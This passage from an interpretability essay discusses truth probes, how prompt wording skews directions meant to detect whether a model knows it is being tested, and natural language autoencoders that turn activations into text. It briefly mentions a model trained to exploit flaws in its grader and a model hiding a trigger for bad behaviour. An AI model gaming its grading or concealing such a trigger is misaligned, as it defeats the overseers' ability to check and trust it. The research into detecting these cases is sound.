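|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | No | No |
| People use only ten per cent of their brains. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Chad. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 48,713 + 26,958 = 75,671 | Yes | No, since hardly anyone has considered it | No |

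All three candidates fit the first two rows perfectly, so a probe trained on thousands of such statements would not separate them. New sums are especially useful because a model can work out the answer even if no text contains it. A result on popular myths is harder to interpret because the model may have learned the myth as a fact, in which case its state would refer to truth but be mistaken.

Levinstein and Herrmann's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets four requirements: accuracy, coherence between related statements, uniformity across subjects, and use. These resemble Harding's, except that the paper treats the requirement that misrepresentation be possible as redundant. They would exclude the direction that tracks whether a city and a country belong together, because it fails on negated statements. A state that represented the opinion of a well-informed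 public might still meet all four.

By 2026 the evidence, including experiments by Ying and colleagues on truth within fiction, favoured several related directions over a single one. Role-play changes a model's internal representation of which claims are factual, which suggests another rival referent, namely what the current speaker would assert. That would explain the change more simply than truth does, although a model might also have a truth direction that moves with the context.

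Another difficulty is that a direction's scores can depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a direction by subtracting the average activity on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairings, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of the same model family, the correlation between model size and score was +0.94 for one pairing and −0.82 for another. Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models.

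Directions from different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average, while directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical. A direction with no information about testing also reproduced much of the published scores, because the two groups of test items differed in style.

Noël points out that researchers often build truth directions by the same subtraction, but did not measure any. A direction built from a single wording may partly reflect that wording, so a convincing finding should hold when the phrasing changes as well as when the subject changes. Noël's result doesn't show that models lack a representation of truth or of being tested.

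### Turning states into words

Two recent methods use all of ordinary language instead of a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which trains two copies of a language model. One copy receives a layer's activity and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activity close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers chose this indirect check because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so they have no correct answer to compare the description with.

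They measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activity).

Guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

They also tested whether the model used what the descriptions said. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and cheese, reconstructed the activity from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only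 about half the time. In another experiment, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd ones. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this result is better evidence than the rhyme that the description had captured something about the model's situation.

A description can help with reconstruction and still contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

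Human categories enter the method before the main training begins. The researchers first trained the first copy to write sensibly, using summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Without this initial training, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, so accurate reconstruction does not require a description that people can read. In the finished systems, they found little sign that the descriptions contained a private code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

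Suppose a state has no good verbal match, as with the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues propose. The first copy must still write four or five snippets of text, so it may give the nearest familiar concept or omit the distinction. If two states 2 units apart get the same description, the second copy can do no better on average than return their midpoint, with a squared error of 1 for each. If such pairs are rare, the overall score hardly changes, and a reader would not know that anything was missing. Swapping one state for the other would show whether the lost distinction affects the model's behaviour.

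Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about information that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it. It is unclear how common such cases are. But the method can also find things that a fixed set of directions misses. In an audit of a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading system, sparse autoencoders picked out individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The method's descriptions connected these habits to the grading flaws, but only when the researchers read an earlier layer of the model.

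Pierucci and colleagues explain that the Jacobian lens looks for patterns of activity that raise the probability of words appearing later in the model's output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the lens, call the resulting set of patterns J-space. By definition, a state in J-space can influence what the model says, so the lens offers evidence of use as well as a verbal label. But it could miss a state that affects behaviour without favouring any particular word. And a state that makes the word "wolf" more likely need not refer to wolves, as the classifier that relied on snow illustrates.

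### What a report should contain

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate four things that researchers may have shown about a state. It may be sensitive to a property, so that one can infer the property from the state. It may be specific to the property, so that little else makes it vary. It may be invariant to other properties, and it may be functional, meaning that later processes use it. They measure sensitivity as

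I(s; r) / H(s),

the share of the uncertainty about property s that the state r removes.

In their example, half the apples in an experiment are ripe, all the ripe ones are red and the rest are green. A state that responds only to colour then has a sensitivity to ripeness of 1. If the experiment instead uses a variety in which colour and ripeness are independent, that sensitivity falls to 0. The first experiment could not have shown that the state responds to colour rather than ripeness, because it never varied the two separately.

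None of these writers proposes the format below, but it combines their advice. The right-hand column applies it to a truth direction.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the state tracks | Separates true from false simple statements, including negated ones; give the scores for new subjects and for several wordings |
| What it does downstream | Pushing along it makes the model more likely to label a false statement true; list the other properties whose readings stayed the same |
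| Candidate referents | Truth; common belief; probability of appearing in text; what the current speaker would assert |
| Test that would separate them | New sums, popular myths and unlikely truths, each inside and outside role-play |

Researchers who have no name for what a state tracks can still fill in the first two entries with examples and measurements. In the third entry, they can list the closest familiar concepts along with "none of these", as long as the fourth entry describes a result that would support that answer.
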